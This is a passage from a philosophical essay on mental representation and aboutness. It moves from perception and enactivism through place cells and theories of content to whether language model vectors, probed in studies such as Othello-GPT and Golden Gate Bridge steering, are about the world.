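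Moran's own solution is that hallucinations must, by their nature, have an abnormal cause. A man who sees a kettle then cannot also be having a hallucinatory experience, and relationalists may describe hallucination in any positive terms they like. But an opponent can ask whether the brain activity produces some event regardless of what caused that activity. If it does, the event occurs both in the man who sees a kettle and in the man who hallucinates one, and calling it a hallucination only in the second man does not stop it from screening off the kettle in the first. Moran must deny that such an event occurs, and so must explain how the distant causes of a brain state can change the kind of experience it produces.

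In *The "screening-off" argument for epistemic disjunctivism*, Hellie instead rejects Martin's assumption that if one inner condition sometimes underlies a broad mental property, nothing else ever does. Without that assumption, some matching hallucinations could be purely subjective and others could have content. Ori Beck and Farid Masrour (the latter in 2025) concede more to their opponents. They hold that seeing is a basic relation without content, but that it can share its conscious character with hallucination.

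Tyler Burge thinks that vision science has already refuted disjunctivism, since it explains perception and illusion by the same kinds of state. French, Phillips and colleagues quote his remark that "Hegel's claim that there are seven planets comes to mind". His objection is serious only if the states that vision science describes are the conscious experiences that relationalists have in mind. A relationalist can accept that the visual system forms the same representation of edges in both cases, but deny that seeing a kettle consists in having that representation. Relationalists who say this still accept representations as posits of vision science.

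### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, to argue that cognitive science might do without inner representations. Mills needed their engines to run at a steady speed although the load and the steam pressure varied. In Watt's governor, the engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the throttle valve. As it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. An engineer might instead build a device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve, but Watt's governor has no such stages.

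Van Gelder describes the arms by an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the speed of the engine, *n* is a gearing constant, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* depends on friction at the hinges. The first term represents the outward push on the arms as they spin, the second the downward pull of gravity and the third the friction that slows their movement. A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes with the throttle setting, which depends on θ.

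If the spindle turns steadily, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel out, at cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). With arms half a metre long, this gives an angle of about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute, 60 degrees at 60 turns and 69 degrees at 70. Van Gelder denies that the angle represents the speed. When the load suddenly changes, the angle lags behind the speed, and at every moment each affects how the other is changing. He thinks the two equations describe this mutual influence completely, and that calling the angle a representation adds nothing.

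William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it that way. The valve has no contact with the flywheel and responds to the angle instead. It regulates the engine only because the angle varies with the speed. On this view, the lag makes the representation slightly inaccurate at most. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument, admits that Bechtel's reply may be partly convincing.

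Bechtel seems right that the equations leave something out. They describe how the governor moves, but not why Watt connected the valve to the arms, which an engineer would also want to know. He did so because the angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed. But if carrying information is enough for representation, a great many things are representations. The standard by which the arms' lag is an inaccuracy also comes from the people who wanted a steady engine, so any aboutness here is derived, in the sense used earlier.

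Whichever of them is right, the governor is also a poor model of a mind in one respect, because the engine's speed acts on the governor's arms all the time and nothing has to stand in for a speed that is absent. *embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) suggests that opponents of representation should think instead about the MONIAC, a computer that works by moving water. Its water levels stand for sums of money in an economy, and any explanation of what the machine is for has to mention this.

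### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar case by building robots. Most robots of the early 1980s used their sensors to make a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. They were slow, and the model went out of date if somebody moved a chair. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) describes robots made of many parallel "activity producers", each connecting sensing directly to movement.

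The lowest layer in such a robot might only turn it away from obstacles. A second layer makes it wander, and a third moves it toward distant places. Each layer runs continuously, and a higher one can override a lower one, but none sends a description of the room to a central planner. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, drove round offices collecting empty drinks cans. When its arm had brought the hand to a can, the fingers closed because an object had broken a beam of light between them, not because the hand had received a command to close. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) repeats Brooks's slogan, "the world is its own best model", in arguing for more such designs.

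Herbert shows that a machine can do something useful in a changing environment without a central model. It doesn't show that the machine lacked any representations, and Brooks didn't claim that it did. A historical study also titled *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected the detailed world models of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

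### Hutto and Myin on information and content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a more thorough rejection of content in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017). Enactivists think that minds consist in the active dealings of living things with their surroundings. Hutto and Myin add that the most basic minds, including those of animals and infants, have no content at all. Their main argument is about information:

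1. A state has content only if it presents things as being a certain way, so that it can be correct or incorrect.
2. The only kind of information that natural science finds in the world apart from minds and their practices is covariation, as when the number of rings in a tree varies with its age.
3. Covariation is not content. The rings don't claim that the tree is eighty years old, and if a strange summer adds a ring, the tree has not made a mistake.
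4. So a creature cannot get content just by picking up information from its surroundings.

They call the task of explaining where else content could come from the "hard problem of content". The third step is widely accepted. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes the same distinction, and also requires that a system use a state in a way that depends on what the state is about, and that an error count as an error within the system's own organisation.

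Many philosophers accept the whole argument and add something to covariation, usually biological function. A frog's visual state might then mean "fly" because natural selection favoured it for responding to flies. Hutto and Myin agree that selection explains why the frog's snapping is directed at flies, but they deny that it gives the frog's state content that could be true or false. A heart that stops fails in its function without misrepresenting anything. They conclude that the frog is directed at flies without representing them as flies, as food or as anything else.

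The frog's directedness counts as intentionality under the definition used so far, which requires only being about something or directed at it. Such directedness need not be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the mind with a bow, and an arrow can be aimed at a target and miss it without being false. But having a function is not sufficient for intentionality, since the heart has the function of pumping blood and nobody thinks that it is about blood. Hutto and Myin can point out that the frog turns towards a particular fly at a distance and adjusts as the fly moves. However, a sunflower bud also turns with the sun, so they need either to give a reason for excluding it or to accept that it qualifies too. The directedness they describe seems to be a real precursor of thought, though closer to aiming at something than to thinking about it.

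### Where content comes from

Hutto and Myin think content first arises with public language and similar practices. Children learn, with correction from other people, to use words as others do, and in time they can say things that are true or false. Wittgenstein would have been sympathetic to most of this.

Their own argument can be turned against them. If covariation and natural selection cannot produce content, we need to know why covariation and social training can. A child is also corrected for eating with her fingers, which is bad manners but not false. Wu includes enactivism among the theories that, at some step, rely on ideas that apply only to creatures that already represent things. Correction is likely one of those ideas. Telling a child that what she said is false already involves content, and frowning at her does not distinguish falsehood from bad manners.

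Perhaps language differs from manners in how people rely on it. When a man shouts from the kitchen that the kettle is boiling, his wife acts on it without looking. If she keeps finding the kettle cold, she stops trusting him. This ties his words to the state of the kettle, and manners have no such tie. But vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, run up a tree at the leopard call, and come to ignore a caller who is repeatedly wrong. If that is enough for content, content came before language. If it isn't, Hutto and Myin still have to explain what human speech adds. They have made it plausible that shared practices could grow out of habits without content, but they have not explained how those practices came to involve truth.

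### Representation-hungry problems

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in *Doing without Representing?* (1994) that van Gelder and Brooks had chosen easy cases. They called two kinds of problem "representation-hungry". The first kind concerns what is absent, non-existent or merely possible. A woman in her London kitchen, planning a trip to Lima, can compare two routes she has never taken, although nothing in the room varies with either route. The second kind concerns things that are present but have no simple physical feature in common. The woman could easily collect all the wedding presents in the kitchen, even though they share no shape or colour that a sensor could detect.

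The enactivists' best reply is that such tasks depend on language. The traveller has timetables, a map and a friend to talk to, and Le Verrier had pages of calculations about Vulcan. Hutto and Myin never denied that people who can speak have thoughts with content. This reply deals with both examples if enactivists can explain how language got its content.

In a second reply, in 2014, Jan Degenaar and Myin argued that behaviour can suit something absent because of the creature's history, without any state that stands for the absent thing now. A man who avoids a stair that broke last year, for example, needs only altered habits. In a 2002 experiment, Iris van Rooij and colleagues handed people rods of gradually increasing or decreasing length and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each one. A model of the same general type as the governor, with equations and no representations,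 fitted the pattern of answers. The task is a weaker example of imagination than it may sound, since the rod was in the person's hand and the object was in view.

Western scrub jays are a harder case for enactivists. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues let jays learn that they would get no breakfast in one of two rooms. When the birds then had an unexpected chance to store pine nuts in the evening, they stored more in the room where they had gone hungry. Nothing had previously rewarded them for storing food there, so habit alone does not obviously explain what they did. Since jays have no language, enactivists cannot explain every representation-hungry problem by appeal to language, though the experiment doesn't prove that the jays had a state with content about the next morning.

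### The four tests

The four views do unequally well on the tests of object, error, absence and aspect.

| View | Which object | Error | Absence | Aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationalism about seeing | Passes | Only with judgement | Fails | Passes in part |
| Governor and Brooks's robots | Passes for what is present | Only by their makers' standards | Fails | Fails |
| Hutto and Myin's basic minds | Passes for what is present | Failure, but not falsehood | Passes in part | Fails |
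| Hutto and Myin's speakers | Passes, if they can explain content | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition |

Relationalism gives the best answer yet to the puzzle of the two identical kettles. A man sees this kettle and not its twin because this one is part of his experience, so no likeness is needed to determine which one he sees. Error is harder for relationalism to explain, because a relation to a kettle cannot be mistaken. Travis and Brewer place the mistake in the judgement that follows, but a judgement has content. Campbell's standpoints explain how Ava could see Venus in the evening and again in the morning without realising that it was the same planet, but they don't explain what she believes about it at noon with her eyes shut.

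Herbert closes its fingers on the can between them rather than on an identical can across the room, which is all the first test requires. If it carries off somebody's full cup, its makers will call that a mistake, but nothing in Herbert registers it as one. There is also no answer to whether Herbert picked up the can as a can or as a cylinder. Hutto and Myin accept the same result for the frog because they think only speakers present things to themselves as one thing or another.

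Unlike the governor, the sick man who sees a kettle on a bare table, the jay storing tomorrow's breakfast and Le Verrier computing an orbit for Vulcan are all concerned with something that isn't there to act on them. Relationalists set out to explain only seeing, so they can leave memory and thought to another theory. Hutto and Myin can't do this because they set out to explain minds in general.

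## Inner representations as posits of science

A rat that has found food in a maze can get back to it from many starting points and by many routes. A fixed habit, such as turning left at the white wall, would not explain this, because a habit formed on one route helps little on another. Psychologists and neuroscientists therefore posit a map of the maze in the rat's brain, which the rat need not be aware of. Hutto and Myin deny that basic minds need inner representations like this, so the case for the map has to rest on what it explains and on recordings from the rat's brain.

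### Place cells

In the 1970s the neuroscientist John O'Keefe discovered that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Neuroscientists call them place cells. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, reproduces a recording of thirty-two of them from a rat in a square box. One fires when the rat is in the top right corner, another when it is halfway down the left side.

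Once researchers know where each cell fires, they can calculate the most probable location from a short burst of firing. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, did this with about 105 cells in each of five rats, and their estimates were typically about 13 centimetres from the rat's true position.

The firing also runs ahead of the rat. Between six and twelve times a second, activity passes from cells for places at or just behind the animal to cells for places in front of it. Neuroscientists call these runs theta sweeps. They are especially interesting at a fork, where a rat sometimes pauses and looks one way and then the other. *Vicarious trial and error* (Redish, 2016) takes its title from the name psychologists gave this pausing in the 1930s, which implied that the rat was thinking about the future. *Neural Ensembles in CA3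 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal* (Johnson and Redish, 2007) reports that in rats at such a fork, the decoded location ran down one path and then the other. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports that the firing alternated between two upcoming paths at eight cycles a second.

It is harder to show that the rat uses any of this to choose. Yu and colleagues analysed recordings from a maze of movable platforms, where a rat must reach an unmarked goal by a series of detours. The rat waits about ten seconds on each platform, often turning round, before it can step onto one of two others, so the direction it faces, the direction it moves and the direction of the goal often differ. The sweeps pointed towards the goal more consistently than in the direction the rat was facing or moving. They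 also pointed more closely to the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones, even after the researchers allowed for distance.

That is a correlation in five animals, and other recordings complicate it. The rats in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* were foraging, and their sweeps alternated left and right in a fixed pattern that did not fit a search for a goal. On narrow tracks, the related direction signal pointed to the sides, at places where no rat had ever been. Simulations in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* suggest that a regular left-right rhythm in a neighbouring brain region could make place cells look as if they were comparing two paths. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* that rats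 with hippocampal damage choose less accurately in a spatial task, but such damage removes the hippocampus's other functions along with the sweeps. The evidence that the cells track places is therefore much better than the evidence that sweeps are plans.

### What a map would explain

To form a map, place cells must fire in the right places and also have connections that reflect how those places are arranged. As a rat explores, cells for neighbouring places come to excite one another. When the rat is resting, firing can then spread along these connections, sometimes following a route that the rat is about to take. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the rat picks the route whose sequence of cells is shortest. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* supports this kind of explanation by comparing such firing sequences with the routes that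 an artificial agent simulates before it moves.

On this hypothesis, the rat gets to the food because the firing matches the maze. The hypothesis also explains why the rat sets off in the wrong direction if the cells for the north end fire while it is at the south end. Shea adds that mistakes should spread in one direction. In a system that first registers the colour and motion of small patches and then works out how whole surfaces move, an error about a patch can cause an error about a surface, but not the other way round unless there is feedback.

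A complete account of the rat's neurons and muscles might predict every step without mentioning places, but it would not explain why those steps end at the food. That depends on how the firing is related to the maze. This is a good reason to assign content to the firing, but it does not settle what gives the firing its content. Shea admits that cognitive scientists have used representations with great success without agreeing on an answer to this question.

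### The horse and the cow

The simplest answer is that a state is about whatever regularly causes it. A brain state might carry information about horses, just as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed different versions of this *causal-informational theory*.

Suppose that a woman's brain goes into a certain state, H, when she sees a horse, and one dark night a cow puts her into H. We want to call this a mistake, but H might mean "horse, or cow on a dark night", in which case she made no mistake. Anything else that triggered H could be added to its meaning in the same way, so she could never be wrong. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a horse that someone takes for a dog in poor light.

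Choosing the strongest correlation makes matters worse. Suppose H has occurred a hundred times, ninety-five because of a horse and five because of a cow at night. Given H, the chance of a horse is 95 per cent, and the chance of a horse or a cow at night is 100 per cent. A disjunction is never less probable than one of its parts, so this rule favours disjunctions. Shea points out that a brain state usually correlates most strongly with other brain states, which are not what we think it is about. A weak correlation may also matter more to an animal than a strong one, since a noise that only slightly raises the chance of a predator is worth running from.

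Dretske suggested in 1981 that content is fixed while a person is learning, so that H means "horse" because only horses caused it while the person was learning to recognise them. But if the person had seen a cow on a dark night during that period, it would have caused H too. It was only luck that no cow appeared, and that hardly seems enough to determine what H means.

Fodor's own solution was that cows cause H only because horses do. If horses stopped causing H, cows would stop as well, but if she learned to tell cows from horses at night, horses would still cause H. So the cow's power to cause H depends on the horse's, but not the reverse. This captures the idea that mistakes depend on getting things right. But horses cause H only by looking a certain way to her. By the same test, H might mean "thing with a horsy look", and applying it to a cow that has that look in the dark would again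 not be a mistake. Fodor could answer that no single look is essential, since she can also recognise a horse by its whinny or its hoofprints. But he would still have to explain why these connections depend on one another as they do, without assuming that H already means "horse".

### What the frog's eye is for

Functions offer another way to distinguish correct from incorrect causes. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is what kept ancestral hearts in existence. According to *teleosemantics*, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed in the 1980s, functions of this kind determine the content of a state.

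For Millikan, what a state represents depends mainly on whatever uses the state. When a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that vary with the dance. In Shea's example, two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. The dance means that there is nectar there, because nectar at that spot made such flights useful to earlier bees. If there is none today, the dance is wrong, however the dancer came to perform it.

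The standard example in this debate is the frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that certain fibres in a frog's optic nerve fire when a small dark object moves across its field of view. The frog snaps at such objects, which in a pond are usually flies, but it will also snap at a small pellet. A theory based only on causes has no obvious reason to call this a mistake, but teleosemantics does, because snapping evolved as a way to catch food and pellets don't feed frogs.

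Millikan's and Neander's accounts disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake about what it sees. In the ponds where frogs evolved, flies, frog food and small dark moving things were mostly the same objects, so selection for detecting one was mostly selection for detecting the others. Millikan's approach favours food as the content of the frog's state, because getting food explains why the snapping helped. Karen Neander looked instead at what the detector is supposed to respond to, and concluded that it represents a small, dark, moving thing. On her view the frog sees the pellet correctly, even though the pellet is not food. Both accounts exclude most of the endless list of other possible contents. Perhaps we should not expect the content of a frog's state to be as exact as the meaning of an English word.

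Selection over generations also fails to explain learned states, such as a rat's state for a laboratory maze or a person's state for kettles, which presumably were not inherited. Millikan derives the functions of learned states from the functions of the mechanisms that produce them. Shea doubts that this works when the mechanism is very general. If a woman learns to recognise a loon's song through a mechanism for finding patterns in sound, the function of that mechanism does not determine whether her new state is about loons, this particular loon, or only the sound.

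Learning can supply a function of its own, however. In an example from Dretske (1988), an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light indicates a peanut there. The peanut explains why the habit lasted, so the animal's inner response to the light comes to mean that there is a peanut on the right. Shea extends this to processes that can make an outcome persist: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's own survival. He also allows functions that come from deliberate design.

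### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This *Swampman* walks and talks as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so according to teleosemantics none of his states is about anything. Many people find that absurd, because if Swampman reaches for a kettle, it seems natural to say that he wants tea.

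A defender can reply that we use content to explain why a creature succeeds or fails, and that nothing yet counts as success for Swampman at the moment of his creation. Shea thinks this reply is right about the first moment but doesn't justify requiring an evolutionary history. Once Swampman burns his hand, learns from it and does better next time, his states can have content, although he still has no ancestors.

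That is quite a good answer for something like a map in the hippocampus, but it is less convincing for thoughts. If Swampman said with his first breath that he was thirsty, it would take a strong theory to persuade a listener that he had not expressed a thought. Shea restricts his theory to simpler states and sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness. The epigraph to his book quotes the philosopher Martin Davies, who expected correlation and function to explain the simpler kind of aboutness but probably not the content of beliefs. So someone may accept Shea's account of place cells and still think that Swampman refutes teleosemantics as an account of belief.

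### Maps and mazes

The content of a map seems to depend on how its parts are arranged, which neither a single cause nor a single function captures. A *structural correspondence* is a way of pairing items inside a system with items outside it so that relations among the first match relations among the second. Let *f* pair each place cell with a place. Let V be the relation between two cells when one tends to set off the other, and H the relation between two places that are next to each other. The two structures correspond if, for every pair of cells *a* and *b*:

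V(*a*, *b*) if and only if H(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

Suppose a rat can reach its food either by crossing a bridge or by going through a tunnel and along a ledge, and that neighbouring places are about equally far apart. Firing can spread from the cell for the start to the cell for the food in two steps through the cell for the bridge, or in three through the cells for the tunnel and the ledge. Because the connections between the cells match the maze, a circuit that favours the shorter chain will send the rat along the shorter route, over the bridge.

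By itself, such a correspondence does almost nothing to establish that one thing represents another. Anyone can pair five spoons on a table with the maze's five places and call two spoons "linked" when their places adjoin. The spoons then correspond perfectly to the maze. Under a different pairing and a different definition of "linked", they correspond to part of a family tree. Wittgenstein's picture of a cube has the same weakness, since it also fits a prism under another method of projection.

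Shea therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relation among its own states, and the relation in the world must matter for what the system does. The correspondence must also help explain how the system succeeds. He contrasts the rat with vervet monkeys and their alarm calls. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the three calls that matches "higher than". The monkeys never compare the calls in this way, so the calls don't represent height. In the rat, the firing does follow the connections, and distance matters to an animal looking for food.

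Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, finds broad agreement that use of this kind is needed. He quotes a formulation on which success should depend on how closely the inner structure resembles the outer one. This makes the hypothesis testable in principle. If researchers could strengthen the connection between the cells for two distant places, the rat should start to treat the long route between them as a short one. Artiga (2026), however, argues that on any interpretation it is unclear whether structural representation can play the role that recent theories give it.

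The correspondence also doesn't determine which maze the map is about. If a laboratory builds two identical mazes, the rat's map fits both. To single one out, we have to add that the rat explored that maze and navigates it, which are facts about the rat's history and surroundings.

### Twin Earth

*Externalism* is the view that what a state is about depends partly on such facts. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1975 by imagining a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, which he calls XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both ask for "water". Apart from the water in their bodies, which we can ignore, they are exactly alike inside. Yet the first man is asking for H₂O and the second for XYZ, so what is inside them does not determine what their word refers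 to.

Putnam's argument was about words, but other philosophers, notably Tyler Burge, extended its conclusion to thoughts. An opponent can reply that the two men share a thought about the clear, drinkable liquid around here. They may well share it, but "here" refers to a different place for each man, so the thought is still about a different liquid for each.

All three theories of content are externalist, since they appeal to causes, history or a relation with things outside the mind. They can explain why a man remembers his own kettle and not its twin without relying on any difference between two mental pictures. They also pose a problem for the way of ideas, because a thinker who examined only his own ideas could not find in them the difference between water and XYZ.

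### Ramsey's job description

A state with a cause, a history and an effect may still not represent anything. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asks what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation, a question he calls the *job description challenge*. A gun's firing pin is designed to respond reliably to the trigger and set off the cartridge, but nobody thinks that it represents the trigger. It is just a link in a chain of causes. Ramsey argues that many so-called detectors in brains are no different, and that calling them representations adds nothing.

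The frog's detector is open to the charge that it is merely a relay. A small dark thing moves, the fibres fire and the frog snaps. Millikan can say that the detector has a function, but a gun's firing pin also has a function and represents nothing. Ramsey thinks maps and models have a better claim to be representations, because a system can use them in place of what they stand for. The governor's arms are never used this way. Nor is a place cell that fires when a rat is in a corner and prompts it to press a lever there. But if the rat uses a sequence of place cells to choose between two routes before taking either, the sequence stands in for a journey that has not happened.

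So the case for calling place cells a map depends heavily on the disputed evidence about planning. If the sweeps were only a rhythm and the resting sequences had no effect on the rat's choices, much of that case would disappear. Ramsey's argument would also reclassify a good deal of neuroscience. Tonneau notes Ramsey's conclusion that theories of this kind have more in common with behaviourism than cognitive scientists may want to admit, and sees it as part of a "growing turmoil" over representation.

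### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan accepts that brains compute but doubts that content is part of the scientific theory. In *How to think about mental content* (2014), she argues that a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. She calls the claim that its states are about edges or places a *gloss*, an informal commentary that connects the computation to the creature's surroundings and the questions we wanted to answer.

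In David Marr's theory of early vision, for example, part of the visual system takes in the intensity of light at each point, smooths it, and finds where it changes most sharply. We say that the result represents edges because, in our world, sharp changes in light often come from the edges of things. In a world where they came from something else, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but a theorist would describe its output differently. Similarly, Egan could say that the rat's circuit finds short paths through a network of connected cells, and that talk of places is our gloss.

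Shea can reply that the path through the cells explains the rat's success only because it matches a path through the maze. Egan can accept the match and the rat's learning and still deny that there is a further fact about what the cells represent. But Shea doesn't posit a further fact either. He thinks that having content *consists in* having the right organisation, functions and relations to the world, which the rat has whether or not anyone is studying it. The two differ mainly over whether these facts leave a theorist any choice about which content to attribute. They seem to leave some for the frog, since "food" and "small dark moving thing" suit different explanations, but they leave much less for the rat. Wu adds that even if content is a gloss, somebody still has to explain why some systems are eligible for one and others, such as kidneys, are not.

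### Do brains read maps?

None of these theorists says that the rat perceives its place cells, so Reid's objections to ideas as inner objects do not apply to their theories, and a map in the rat's brain is not evidence for Locke's theory of ideas.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that brains do not see, believe, interpret or represent, because only a whole animal can do such things. They call attributing these activities to a brain the *mereological fallacy*, which is closely related to Kenny's homunculus fallacy. They object in particular to talk of maps in the brain. A real map has conventions for reading it, and people who use them. Neural activity may correlate with features of the world, but that does not make it a map, and there is nobody in the brain to read one.

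Shea answers that nothing in the system has to understand its representations. A bee that watches a dance is disposed to fly in a certain direction, and this disposition, together with its history, gives the dance its meaning. Similarly, firing passes from one place cell to the next because of the connections between them, and no inner spectator has to notice where it is going.

Bennett and Hacker can respond that "map" is then only a metaphor, and a misleading one. They are right that the word came from maps that people read, but physicists also took "force" and "work" from ordinary life and gave them exact meanings. "Map" has a fairly exact meaning here, in terms of connections, places and use, and under that meaning the firing can be wrong about where the rat is. The metaphor is harmless if a neuroscientist can restate every step without words like "reads" or "decides".

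Their warning is more useful when no such restatement is given. The psychologists of the 1930s implied that the *rat* was thinking about the future, which is at least the right kind of thing to say of an animal, but a scientist who says that the hippocampus is thinking about the future is no longer talking about the animal. A scientist who infers from alternating sweeps that the rat is deliberating needs a further argument, since place cells could alternate in an animal that was thinking of nothing.

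### The posit and the species

The rat does not notice its map, just as a person does not notice Aquinas's species. Psychologists also had to infer the map from what rats can do, before anyone had recorded from a place cell.

But the map matches the maze only in its pattern of relations, with one cell activating another where one place adjoins another. Williams stresses that the inner relation need not be the same as the outer one. The cells for a corner are not arranged in a corner, and Shea notes that neighbouring cells in the hippocampus do not even stand for neighbouring places. Nobody says that the map shares the form of the maze in the way that a girl's intellect, on the theory of formal identity, shares the form of a horse.

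A Thomist might suggest that the pattern is a form, which exists in one way in the maze and in another way in the rat. This is an attractive way to modernise Aquinas, and it resembles Panaccio's reading of his theory. But the five spoons have the same pattern and do not represent the maze, so sharing the pattern is not enough. The Thomist would have to add something about how the rat uses the pattern, and that use would then largely explain why the pattern is about the maze.

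The two also have different roles. The species is supposed to make someone aware of a thing or able to understand what it is, while the map is supposed to explain how a rat gets to its food, and could do so even if the rat were aware of nothing. If the rat is aware of where the food is, the firing that guides it may also be a representation as means, but recordings of place cells do not settle whether it is one.

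## Whether a language model's internal states are about the world

A language model works on numbers. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("statistical" might become "stat" and "istical"). Each token has a number in a fixed list, and the model replaces that number with a vector, a long row of numbers. The vector then passes through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies it by stored numbers called weights, mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result to the vector. At the first layer the vector reflects little more than the token itself, while later layers bring in the context. The model turns the last vector into a probability for every token in its list, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the model predicts the next token in a vast number of passages, and after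 each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. Most developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

If these vectors carry content, they are vehicles in the sense used earlier. People can learn about kettles from a model's output, as they can from a book. It is less clear whether a vector inside the model is about kettles in its own right, as the firing of a rat's place cells may be about a maze, or only because people interpret it that way.

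### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, he looks up the shapes of the characters, and he passes back the characters that the book prescribes. Chinese speakers find his answers perfectly good, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything just by running a program, since it has nothing that the man lacks. His argument depends on the premise that following rules about the shapes of symbols never supplies their meaning.

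In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to. Harnad assumed that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. He thought some symbols must connect to things through the senses, and he called the task of explaining this connection the *symbol grounding problem*.

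The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the word with coconuts. Their premise is that nobody can work out what a language is about from its form alone. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when something new happened, such as one islander asking how to use two sticks to fight off a bear. Current models handle requests like that well, but an octopus that gave sound advice about bears might still have no internal states that were about bears.

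Many current models take in photographs and speech, run programs and search the web, and some control robots. Williams mentions a 2022 system in which a robot, on hearing about a spilled drink, finds a sponge and wipes up the spill. Bender and Koller's premise may be true, but it doesn't apply to a system like this, which has more than the form of a language. The robot also goes some way towards meeting Harnad's demand. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks multimodal models still fall short, because text tends to dominate what they produce and they often describe things that are not in the picture. But these faults only show that a model's connection to the picture is poor, just as a short-sighted man who misdescribes a photograph because he relies on what he has heard about it has still seen it.

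Adding a camera does not affect Searle's premise. In 1980 he considered a robot with a camera and replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the Chinese room. Images do reach a language model as vectors, like all its other input.

But an externalist can accept Searle's premise and still resist his conclusion. If causes, history and use help determine what a state is about, then neither rules nor the contents of a human head are enough to determine it. A trained model has a history and surroundings as well as rules. Searle also focuses on what the man knows, but the man is only one component of the system, and a place cell has no knowledge of mazes either. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and so become the whole system, yet still understand no Chinese. This reply is more persuasive about understanding than about aboutness, because the man might have a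 state he never notices that is about horses and explains why his answers about horses are correct.

### Changing a vector to see what happens

Researchers can look for such states by decoding a model's vectors, then altering them to see what changes. In the best-known early study, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model was given neither a board nor the rules, yet nearly every move it predicted was legal. The researchers trained probes, small separate networks that used the model's vectors to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were right about 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the vectors in mid-game until a probe gave a different colour for one square, the model switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could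 have led to that position. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the training with seven models, including larger ones such as Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that these models had also learned the layout of the board.

These results are hard to explain if the models had only memorised sequences of moves. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas nothing people write about horses determines what horses are like. The altered moves also don't show that the vectors are about an Othello board rather than another system with the same structure.

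*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a richer case from 2024. Templeton and colleagues found a direction in the vectors of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in different languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model output "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The direction therefore affects what the model writes, though raising it so far above its normal range is a crude way to find out what it normally does.

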